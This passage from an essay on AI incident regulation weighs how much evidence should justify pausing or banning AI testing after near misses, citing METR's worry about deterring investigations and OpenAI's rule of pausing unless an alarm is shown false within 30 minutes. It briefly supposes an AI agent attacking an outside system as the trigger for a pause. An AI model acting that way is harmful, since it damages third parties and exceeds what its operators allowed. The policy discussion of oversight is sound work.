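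A low standard of evidence could also make companies less honest about failures. METR admits that, while drafting its report, it considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting investigators. A company that expects a ban after every reported near miss has a reason to stop looking for them. Regulators can reduce that incentive by punishing concealment more severely than the incident.

Supporters of early action can reply that arbitrary power comes mainly from secret standards and orders with no end date. A published rule could stop a line of testing for two weeks after any agent attack on an outside system. That would set a low bar for action, but it would treat every company alike. OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for itself. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

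That reply works for short pauses, where a false alarm does little harm, but not for indefinite bans. A government could keep renewing a two-week pause until it amounted to a ban, so each renewal should require new evidence, such as a repeat of the failure with the same safeguards customers get. People who believe a catastrophe could happen before investigators finish will still find this too slow, while those who think near misses almost never lead to catastrophe will object even to the first two weeks. More incident reports may not settle that disagreement, because it is about how likely a near miss is to lead to catastrophe, which nobody has yet seen happen.
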